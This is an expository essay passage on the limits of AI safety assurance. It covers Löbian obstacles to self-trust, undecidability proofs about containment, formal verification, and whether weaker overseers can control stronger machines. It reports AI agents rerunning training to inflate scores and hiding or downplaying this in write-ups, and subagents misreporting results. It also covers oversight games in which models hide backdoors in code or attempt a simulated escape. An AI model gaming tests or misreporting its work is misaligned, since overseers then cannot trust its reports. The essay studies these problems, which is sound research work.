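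Now suppose the suggestion is to replace the machine with a successor that has the same cautious design but a cleverer suggesting component. Both machines use the same system of axioms, T, which might be the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC. A person who believes that whatever T proves is true will happily approve the successor. The machine cannot, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". For any system T that contains enough arithmetic, the theorem states:

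If T proves (□P → P), then T proves P.

T can prove "if I can prove P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □P → P, and add to T the assumption that P is false. The enlarged system proves that T does not prove P, and therefore that adding "P is false" to T causes no contradiction. This means the enlarged system proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "P is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves P.

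The difficulty for the machine arises as follows, where "safe" means at least as good as the default:

1. By reading the successor's code, the machine can prove that the successor will either take the default action or take some action a for which T proves "a is safe".
2. The machine doesn't know which action the successor will choose, so it needs a general rule: for every action a, if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.
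3. If T proved this rule, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove "a is safe" for every action a, however disastrous.
4. A T that is any use as a test of safety therefore cannot prove the rule, and the machine cannot use this argument to approve its successor.

MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. The machine rejects an improvement that people can see is sound, and so stays as it is. The obstacle does not show that the successor is dangerous.

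Giving the machine the missing rule as an axiom is worse. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate this with a machine whose only goal is for a certain button to be pressed at some time, by anyone or anything. The machine reasons that if it does nothing now, its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later. Either way the button gets pressed, so the machine doesn't need to press it now. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. They call this the procrastination paradox. To improve itself, a machine must be able to trust its successor, but if it trusts too easily, each version can leave the essential work to the next.

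### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution uses a sequence of formal systems. T₀ is ZFC, T₁ adds the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A machine that reasons with T₇ can approve a successor that reasons with T₆, but after seven rewrites it reaches T₀ and has to stop. A machine could start with a higher system, but a million rewrites would require starting at least a million levels above T₀, and every successor would have weaker axioms than its designer.

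Fallenstein and Soares also describe an infinite sequence of systems in which each can trust the next, so the rewriting never has to stop. This trust extends only to some statements, roughly those that say a checkable condition holds at every time. One such condition is "Up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world", so the restriction may be less serious than it sounds.

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a post written after a MIRI workshop, accepts that the methods then available avoided both the obstacle and the paradox, but gives examples of what they still couldn't do. Suppose a machine that is short of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. When it reads the note a week later, it can conclude that it once proved the theorem but, for the same Löbian reason, not that the theorem is true. Most of these machines also couldn't copy a decision that an identical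 machine had already worked out. One reader defended that last restriction, arguing that some particular version of the machine must actually have done the checking, rather than relying on another version to do it.

Another approach is to use probabilistic reasoning instead of proofs. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem does not hold for such reasoning. But this does not remove every difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and others, fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the method's own future probabilities. It learns to trust its later beliefs, which is close to what a self-improving machine needs.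 However, this is guaranteed only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the guarantee covers a successor's beliefs but not its actions.

Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that choose actions by expected benefit. They assume that the world is "fair", meaning that results depend on what an agent does and not on how it thinks. For any plan in which the agent modifies itself, an equally good plan then produces the same outward behaviour without the modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to change itself. The proof is easy because this agent settles its entire plan in one enormous calculation, so it never has to trust a wiser later self. For a more realistic agent, they first had to assume that its separate decisions never work against one another, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

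This work shows that Löb's theorem does not rule out safe self-improvement. It is much further from showing how to achieve it.

### Successors chosen by test scores

Nobody builds AI systems that choose their successors by proof. Neither a language model nor its makers can write down "has safe goals" as a formula about the billions of numbers in its network. Fallenstein and Soares concede that assuming formal proofs is unrealistic, but argue that logic is a natural tool for reasoning about a successor's source code and that similar problems will probably arise without such proofs. Their defence suits a machine whose goals are written in its code, but is much less convincing for a trained network, because reading the network's source code reveals little about the goals it has learned.

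Proof could still protect parts of such a system. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs which modify themselves should have to supply proofs with their modifications, and argues that progress in verification and language models makes this worth revisiting. If people keep the proof checker outside the part that the machine can rewrite, no version of the machine has to vouch for the checker, and the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. The price is that the machine can't improve the checker, and the method covers only properties that someone can state precisely. (No algorithm can decide for every possible system whether a safety property will survive the next modification, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues, but a designer can reject any modification that comes without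 a proof.)

In practice, experiments in self-improvement select systems by test score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several examples, including the Darwin Gödel Machine. It builds a branching archive of coding agents that modify their own code, and keeps agents according to their scores on two sets of programming tasks. These scores replace the proofs used in Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine. Selection of this kind preserves whatever the tests measure. If they measure only programming, nothing in the procedure makes the risk of losing a safe goal fall from one generation to the next, and a change that made an agent less safe but better at programming would spread.

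When developers train a new model largely from scratch, they can try again to instil the right goals, so a fault in the old model need not pass to the new one. The product of probabilities describes this process poorly as long as people examine each generation afresh. It becomes a better description as AI systems take over the research, write the training data and judge the results.

### AI systems as AI researchers

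The amount of that work AI systems can do is changing quickly. *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, reports that the time horizon of leading models rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by the spring of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes about half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation organisation METR, reported further rapid progress that was becoming harder to measure.

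Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could also do research that has no automatic score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and asked researchers who had written the original papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, dropped them after small and unconvincing tests, and then spent days polishing negative results. They also lost track of explicit instructions about page limits and how long to explore, which shows that an agent may stop following a rule even within a single long task.

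The agents reviewed their own work in about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The reviews therefore don't show that AI systems can already judge research they can't yet do, an ability that would be valuable for checking successors.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test by the research group Epoch AI that measured success numerically. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique, and Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Newer models that probably knew the human method from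 their training data did better, but still failed to match it.

Both studies leave room for doubt about how far AI research is from automation. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and some of the core team were already known to doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. They also mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, which may partly explain its failure in Epoch's test. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

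The models' write-ups in Epoch's test matter more than their scores for whether safe goals survive. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better result, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out altogether. Both models also exaggerated in their write-ups how new their methods were. Owen and Bye can't say how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, but they conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research carefully.

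Kirgis and colleagues found almost the opposite. Their agents abandoned attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and hid nothing in the final papers. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it too reported a negative result honestly. The tasks may explain the difference. Epoch asked the models to raise a number, and rerunning the training raised it, whereas a lucky run would have done little to improve a badly argued paper. This is only a guess from a handful of runs, but it is worrying because a safety test for a successor would probably also produce a number.

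Suppose an unsafe successor has a 5% chance of passing such a test by luck. If the machine in charge runs the test twenty times and reports only the best result, the successor has a 64% chance of appearing to pass. Better tests might still miss some faults. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

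## What computability theory proves about checking a machine for safety

A machine may pass a safety test by luck, or may behave differently outside the test. Overseers would prefer a procedure that analyzes a machine's code and determines whether the machine is safe in every situation it could meet. Computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can and cannot work out, shows that no procedure can do this for every program. Inferring from this theorem that people could never contain a superintelligence, as some writers do, requires further assumptions that are much easier to doubt than the theorem itself.

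### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that takes any program and any input and determines, in finite time, whether the program will stop on that input. Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

Suppose a program called Halts(P, x) always predicts correctly whether program P stops on input x. A programmer could then write another program, Contrary, that takes the code of any program P and runs Halts(P, P). Contrary loops forever if Halts predicts that P stops on its own code, and stops at once if Halts predicts that P never stops. When Contrary runs on its own code, it therefore loops if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop. The prediction is wrong either way, so Halts cannot exist.

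The halting problem is therefore undecidable, which means no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that prints one word and then stops.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has such a property. Doubling a number is one example. For any program T and input I, one can write a second program that runs T on I, discards the output, and then doubles the number it was given. This second program doubles numbers if T stops on I, and otherwise never reaches the doubling step. A procedure that could always recognise doubling would therefore solve the halting problem.

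It is also often easier to confirm that a program breaks a safety rule than that it obeys one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant, under the rule that no program may ever open a certain safe. Watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but after any number of harmless steps, the next one might open the safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules with machine-checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing an unsafe one. For example, a program might search the even numbers above 2 for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and open the safe if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when the paper appeared in November 2026. Other rules are even harder to check.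 If a program must eventually answer every customer, watching it cannot even confirm a violation, because a missing answer might still come.

### A proof that no procedure can always predict harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to dangerous machines. Their proof takes only a few steps:

1. Let R be a program and D its input, which for a superintelligence is the state of the world. Suppose a function Harm(R, D) always returns, in finite time, TRUE if running R on D harms people and FALSE if it doesn't.
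2. A second function, Control(R, D), would use Harm to block every harmful run and allow all the others. This is what they mean by containment.
3. Take any program T and any input I, and write a program HaltHarm(T, I) with two lines. The first line runs T on I. The second runs HarmHumans(), an instruction that harms people and takes a finite time.
4. The first line harms nobody, because T is sealed off from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms people if it reaches its second line, which happens exactly if T stops on I.
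5. Now apply Harm to HaltHarm. It must return TRUE if T stops on I and FALSE if T runs for ever.
6. Harm would then solve the halting problem for every T and I. This is impossible, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but it rules out only a perfect check, one that blocks every harmful run and allows every harmless one. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best people can hope for in practice is an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. Those errors could all be harmless runs blocked unnecessarily. A check that blocks everything never lets harm through, and a more useful one could allow only programs that come with a proof of safety.

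Control also has to decide before the program starts. A guard that watched the program run could step in when it reached HarmHumans(), without ever having predicted whether it would get there. (This is easy only because harm is a single labelled instruction in the proof, which it isn't in the world.)

To extend the result from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine, an abstract computer that can carry out any computation, because the machine and the world are arbitrarily complex. They also require the state of the world to include every input that such a computer could take, and the machine's language to contain HarmHumans(). From this, they conclude that containment is incomputable. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent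 solution*, similarly argue from Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways.

But the ability to run any program is common. Every web browser has it, because web pages contain programs in a general-purpose language. If a superintelligence ran whatever program people gave it, including harmful ones, no procedure could sort all its possible inputs into harmful and harmless ones. It would still be easy to tell that the machine as a whole was unsafe, since someone could give it a program consisting of the single line HarmHumans(). Browsers deal with this problem by denying web pages access to most of the computer, so they don't need to predict what a page's program will do.

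### The order to disobey

*On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses self-reference to argue that complete obedience is impossible. If a machine that must follow every order is told "Disobey!", obeying requires it to disobey, and disobeying means it has failed to follow an order. The argument resembles the liar paradox, "This sentence is false". Yampolskiy distinguishes such an order from one that is merely impossible to carry out, such as drawing a four-sided triangle, because following the order to disobey violates it.

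The paradox shows that nothing can obey every sentence people can say. But it applies equally to a soldier or a voice-controlled lamp, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence. Yampolskiy grants that people can verify and fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. That program avoids the paradox because it accepts only moves, and no move means "disobey". A stop button avoids it for the same reason. To direct, correct and stop a machine, people don't need it to obey orders that have no consistent meaning.

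### Arbitrary programs and particular machines

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts the mathematics but not the conclusion. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. The researchers give the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends, which is completely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The researchers also reject the added assumption, because designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and the problems people want solved don't seem to require one that does.

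Whether one particular machine is safe is always decidable in the technical sense, because either a program that just prints "safe" or one that just prints "unsafe" gives the right answer. The difficulty is finding out which program is right, and the undecidability theorem doesn't show that this is impossible.

No procedure can tell for Turing machines of every size which ones stop, but Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't rule out an answer for a given size. They mention that about 40 machines with five internal states were still unsolved when they wrote. In 2024 the Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled all the five-state cases with a computer-checked proof.

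Still, some safe programs cannot be proved safe by particular methods. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the ZFC axioms and does harm only if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program is harmless, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can prove it harmless from ZFC.

Such programs rarely arise by accident. CSER points out in its reply that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle, and Pérez-Acle's simulations of 2.2 million random programs suggest the same. This is more reassuring about software written by ordinary engineers than about software written by a superintelligence, which could make the effort if it were working against its overseers. The overseers' best defence would be to apply Amin's rule for self-modifying programs to all programs, and reject any that came without a proof. A program built around an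 unsolved puzzle would then be rejected whether or not it was safe.

The Cambridge researchers don't claim that AI will be easy to predict in practice. They consider complex programs with unintended consequences a serious source of risk.

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) raises the separate objection that containment depends partly on how a machine computes. A program might write a secret into its memory, erase it, and then print a harmless answer. Its outputs would match those of a program that never touched the secret, but anyone watching its memory could have read the secret. Rice's theorem covers only properties determined by a program's inputs and outputs, so it leaves open whether containment in Fox's sense is decidable. Some properties outside the theorem are easy to check, such as whether a machine has exactly ten internal states.

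This objection probably changes little. The HaltHarm argument doesn't need Rice's theorem, and a similar contradiction appears to follow for Fox's definition if HaltHarm runs T without revealing anything and then publishes a secret. Fox, too, expects that containment may be undecidable, and cites five experiments in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it, succeeding in three. These experiments are evidence that people can be persuaded, which makes containment harder but doesn't affect whether it is decidable.

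### Machines built to halt

Even if no procedure can check every machine, designers can restrict themselves to machines they know how to check. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI from a finite set of operations that designers have proved to be aligned, so that anything assembled from them is aligned too. The paper also proposes requiring every such machine to stop after a limited number of steps.

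A neural network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers always stops. If the input is L bits long, a checker could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs, so it is decidable whether the network ever gives a bad output. But even 125 characters of plain text take up 1,000 bits, which allows about 10³⁰¹ inputs, too many to test. The 2024 preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* therefore suggests filtering the outputs instead. A "judge function" examines each output before release, and if it rejects one, the system returns a stock answer that the judge is known to accept.

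This guarantee does not hold for agents, because their action loop may never end, and a judge that approves each step separately may miss the steps' combined effect. A counter that forces the agent to stop makes its behaviour decidable again, but not necessarily feasible to check. Pérez-Acle proves that a time limit makes every rule checkable, but that any checker which is always right must use almost the whole limit on some programs. Checking those programs therefore takes about as long as running them.

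Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a machine that always halts isn't necessarily aligned. They also don't solve the problem of writing the judge function, which would have to capture what people want in a form a computer can evaluate.

### Finite machines, changing machines and towers of supervisors

Gumbau Mezquita replies that the difficulty takes another form when only halting machines are considered. Exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But a machine that modifies itself may turn into many other systems, and a universal guarantee would have to cover every possible finite configuration. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 shows that no procedure can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. Even a fixed system can be far too large to search. Chess is finite, so every position has a best move, but there are about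 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to search exhaustively.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modifying machines is Rice's theorem applied to the property of having the same safety status before and after the next modification. The paper goes further than the theorem allows when it concludes that lasting safety can be certified only for a system that has stopped changing what it does. A program that rewrites its own greeting every morning, cycling forever through a list of seven, never stops changing what it does, but a short proof shows that it will never print anything outside the list. The theorem rules out a method that works for every starting system, but it still allows proofs about particular systems. Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem may no longer apply if designers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications. This restriction would reduce the machine's capacity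 for self-improvement, which could be a serious loss in an intelligence explosion.

The paper also argues that using one AI to supervise another cannot guarantee safety. A supervisor weaker than the machine it checks can inspect only part of the machine's behaviour, so it will miss some harmful changes. One strong enough to avoid this is itself a general system that nobody can certify, so it needs its own supervisor, and the top level remains uncertified however many levels people add.

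The first half of the dilemma applies to supervisors that judge a machine by its behaviour on a limited set of inputs, but not to one that checks a proof about the machine's code, because a finite proof can cover infinitely many inputs. A child can follow a proof that doubling any whole number gives an even number, without trying every number. A simple, fixed proof checker could therefore be the top supervisor in the tower, although it would reject safe machines that nobody had proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges this drawback of such schemes, and concedes that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

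The rejoinder counts against the possibility of a universal checker and against the claim that finiteness alone makes checking easy, but it doesn't show that a particular machine designed to make proof easier is impossible to verify.

### What formal verification achieves

Engineers already build some software this way. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program has a stated property. A well-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware and other programs' access to it. Its proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of code. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes another early success, CompCert,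 a verified compiler for the C programming language.

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected AI to make such proofs much cheaper. Language models often write nonsense, but that matters little here because a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The same arrangement would be valuable with a superintelligence, because people could use its proofs without trusting it or being able to find the proofs themselves.

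The costs have since fallen substantially. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which the model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail.

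According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs address whether each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs. Fuzzing and the exhaustive search that Melo and colleagues consider could each cover at most a negligible fraction of them, whereas a proof covers them all by reasoning about the code.

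Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that verification was available only for highly restricted classes of programs, and mentioned train scheduling as an application. That remark is out of date, because the October 2026 proofs cover much more ordinary software. However, they prove only that the software never crashes. A library for reading images could meet that standard and still return the wrong picture every time.

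### From correct code to harmless effects

A better argument from Alfonseca and colleagues is that a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. A proof about code always relies on a model of whatever lies outside the code. The 2026 proofs use a model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, and the guarantee no longer holds if a real computer behaves differently from the model. Engineers can model a processor very accurately because it is designed to follow exact rules, but nobody has a comparable model of an economy or a human body.

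If a machine designs chemical syntheses, engineers might prove that its software never sends a design to the laboratory without a chemist's approval. To prove that none of its designs will ever hurt anyone, they would need a model of biology accurate enough to predict the effects of every compound, and a model of how people would use each one.

They would also need a formula for harm. Fox quotes the philosopher Derek Leben, who asks whether it harms people to insult them, lie to them or trespass on their property, and how likely an injury must be before it counts. If any possibility of harm were enough, a machine could do nothing. The HaltHarm proof avoids this difficulty by treating harm as a single instruction, which a guard could recognise and block. Outside the proof, a machine can use the same instruction to send a birthday greeting or to send a forged order to a power station.

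Neural networks make safety even harder to prove, because their code reveals little about what they have learned. Engineers could prove that a language model's code multiplies and adds correctly, but the same proof would hold whether the model was honest or treacherous.

Proof is better suited to checking the barriers around a superintelligent machine than to checking the machine's judgment. If the hardware works, a verified operating system kernel can guarantee that a program never opens a file without permission, but not that people reading the program's advice can tell whether it is safe to follow.

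## Whether a weaker overseer can predict and correct a stronger machine

Proof can secure the barriers around a machine, but an overseer, whether a person, an institution or a weaker machine, still has to judge the work that comes through them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an argument that no such overseer could succeed because superintelligences would "by definition" be smarter than people, so people would not understand them and "therefore could not control them". This argument is incomplete, since people can have some control over work they don't understand. For example, patients who don't understand a surgery still decide whether the surgeon may operate. More careful arguments start from prediction, a theorem of cybernetics, and speed.

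### Predicting the moves and predicting the win

People cannot predict a more intelligent machine in detail, for the same reason that a machine cannot predict a more intelligent successor. A beginner who could always predict a chess master's next move could play that move herself, and would be as strong as the master.

This rules out only perfect prediction. A chess beginner can guess that a master will recapture a queen, but the moves she fails to predict are mostly the ones that make the master strong. This is a problem for an overseer, who most needs to check the actions she doesn't expect.

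She can still predict who will win. Chess players have Elo ratings, and if one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In chess, a gap of 400 Elo points gives the stronger player an expected score of 10/11, or about 91%, and the formula doesn't use any information about the moves. But this forecast is useful only because everyone knows that chess players are trying to win. If people know a machine's ability but not its goal, they can predict that it will probably achieve the goal, but not what the outcome will be.

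Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. This definition is so strict that nobody controls an architect either. An overseer only needs to know whether the machine will cross certain limits, and she can sometimes know this without understanding its plans. For example, anyone can predict that a grandmaster playing online will not move a rook diagonally, because the website rejects illegal moves.

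### The law of requisite variety

Requisite variety, one of Chin and colleagues' conditions for control, comes from a theorem in Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Ashby derives it from a game between two players, a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table, then the regulator sees the row and picks a column. The outcome is the entry where they meet, and the regulator's goal is to make it *a*.

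| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

This regulator can always get *a* by responding to 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it cannot get *a* when the disturbance is 3, and at least two different outcomes will occur.

Ashby's law generalises this. If a table has r rows and c columns, and no column contains the same outcome twice, then the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c. The reason is that each outcome appears at most once per column, so at most c rows can share it. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

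V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

The argument against human control applies Ashby's law of requisite variety, with the machine as the disturbance and people as the regulator. A superintelligence could do far more things than people have responses for, so people could not keep the outcomes steady. Ashby stresses that no invention can overturn the law, because it concerns the possible arrangements in a table and does not depend on experiment.

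The weak point is the condition that no column repeats an outcome. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that a popular version of the law, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, is false in general. A bacterium copes with a complicated environment by only two actions, moving about at random more or less often. A working stop button is a column with the same entry in every row, because whatever the machine was about to do, it doesn't do it. (Whether a machine would let the button work is a separate problem.)

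Ashby's regulator succeeds if it keeps a few essential variables within acceptable limits, so it doesn't have to produce one exact outcome. A fencer, for example, can't dictate his opponent's attacks, but he can parry well enough to keep his blood volume normal. Overseers might similarly let a machine do its work in many ways, provided that it never exceeds its budget or gains access to the power grid.

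However, an overseer who always presses stop also stops everything useful. To allow good plans and block bad ones, she needs only two responses, so she has enough variety. But she may not know which to choose, and the law does not measure that difficulty.

The law has more force when information has to reach the overseer in time, since a regulator can't do better than its communication channel allows. Ashby sets an exercise about a general whose enemy has ten divisions, each able to vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. Ten signallers, working eight hours a day, each send the general 60 letters a minute at two bits per letter, for a total of 576,000 bits a day. This is less than 6% of the ten million the general would need for complete regulation. Real generals have managed with less, because most manoeuvres don't need a separate answer from headquarters and officers on the spot can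 deal with the rest. The overseer of a very fast machine would presumably need other machines to do the work of those officers.

### The slow chief executive

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, develops the argument from speed in the 2025 essay *Control Inversion*. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand what the machine is doing, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that people could not keep these powers over a superintelligence.

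Part of Aguirre's case assumes a conflict, which people would lose to a faster and better strategist. The more original part assumes a cooperative machine. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. For the company, her eight-hour night lasts 400 hours, or more than two weeks. Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435* that the staff mean well but find ways to bypass her because she is so slow and so seldom available.

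In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Aguirre describes a worker who is a thousand times faster than his client and has orders to invent a fusion reactor. The worker wants to know whether it should produce 10 gigawatts or 100. If the client takes five minutes to reply, the worker waits three and a half days by his own clock, so he decides for himself. After thousands of such decisions, the client gets a reactor but has made few of the decisions about it. Aguirre concludes that autonomy and control are almost opposites, and that people could no more control a superintelligence than a fern could control General Motors.

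The essay's remaining argument is that companies that make their machines wait for approval will lose business to companies that don't, so even control that is technically possible may not last.

The speed gap between a machine and its overseer matters less when the machine's work depends on slow physical processes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects millions of copies of a powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the physical world or other software may slow them down. A reactor takes years to build, so an overseer has time to reject the machine's design, but has no such time when the machine is trading shares or reconfiguring a network.

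People already direct experts who know more than they do. *What Success Might Look Like* imagines Alice, who owns a company run by a superintelligence and remains meaningfully in control even though she cannot follow the details of its work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that AI systems should owe people the duties of a professional adviser, including loyalty, openness and obtaining informed consent for important decisions. Such duties work tolerably well between people because clients can get a second opinion from a rival expert and courts can punish dishonest experts. Consulting a second superintelligence would help Alice only if she had reason to trust it more than the first.

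Reviewing a sample of decisions would give her some control. Suppose her company makes 10,000 decisions a day, she reviews 100 at random, and she recognises a bad one when she sees it. If 3% of the decisions are bad, she has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If exactly one is bad, her chance of finding it is 1%. Sampling can therefore reveal repeated bad decisions, but to prevent a single disastrous one, she has to specify in advance which kinds of decision need her approval.

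Someone who directs a helper only within the limits of their own understanding gives up some of the help they could have had. Conitzer imagines people who serve ants by doing what the ants would want, as defined by the ants' own concepts. In one version, a disease spreads that these people could have stopped if they had spent some time learning about the world. Alice might likewise keep full control of her company but get little from it that she couldn't have thought of herself.

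Aguirre concedes that a controllable superintelligence might be possible in theory, through formal verification and very gradual increases in ability. But he thinks this would require almost a complete reversal of current practice. His argument is therefore less about what a weaker overseer could ever do than about what competing companies are likely to allow.

### Checking work that nobody could have produced

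An overseer can often check a result that she could never have found. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (Andreas Maier, December 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proved how many operations a computer needs for a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. In the standard linear-circuit model, about n√(log n) operations are necessary and sufficient for n data points, compared with n log n for the classic method. The result has a machine-checked proof in Lean. As with verified software, people don't have to trust the AI that produced the proof, but they do need to read the theorem and confirm that it answers their question.

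Much of what people would want from a superintelligence is harder to check. Engineers can calculate whether a new bridge design will carry its load, but doctors may need years of trials to learn whether a drug is safe. A government that follows a machine's economic plan never learns what an alternative would have done. A commenter on Understanding AI writes that when people can't understand what an AI is doing, they must either trust it blindly or give up the benefit.

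Deception makes checks less reliable, even when the overseer is able to carry them out. An honest machine's mistakes don't depend on who is checking, so an inspector who catches 90% of them this year will probably catch about 90% next year. A deceptive machine may choose bad results that this inspector would miss, so the past catch rate is no longer a reliable guide to the future one. Checking a formal proof avoids this problem because an invalid step is invalid whatever the machine's motive.

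### Oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side, the "Houdini", tries to defeat oversight and the other, the "Guard", tries to maintain it. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then used the match results to calculate separate ratings for each model as Guard and as Houdini.

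The researchers expected that as a model's general rating increased, its rating in a particular game would stay flat while it was too weak to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once it had nothing left to learn. A simple counting game showed all three stages. For the four oversight games, they used fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the first Guard's. At that gap, voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

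| Game | The Guard's task | Which role gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group of six | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault hidden in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

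Debate appears to do much better than the other games, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%. None of the games therefore provides reliable oversight at this gap.

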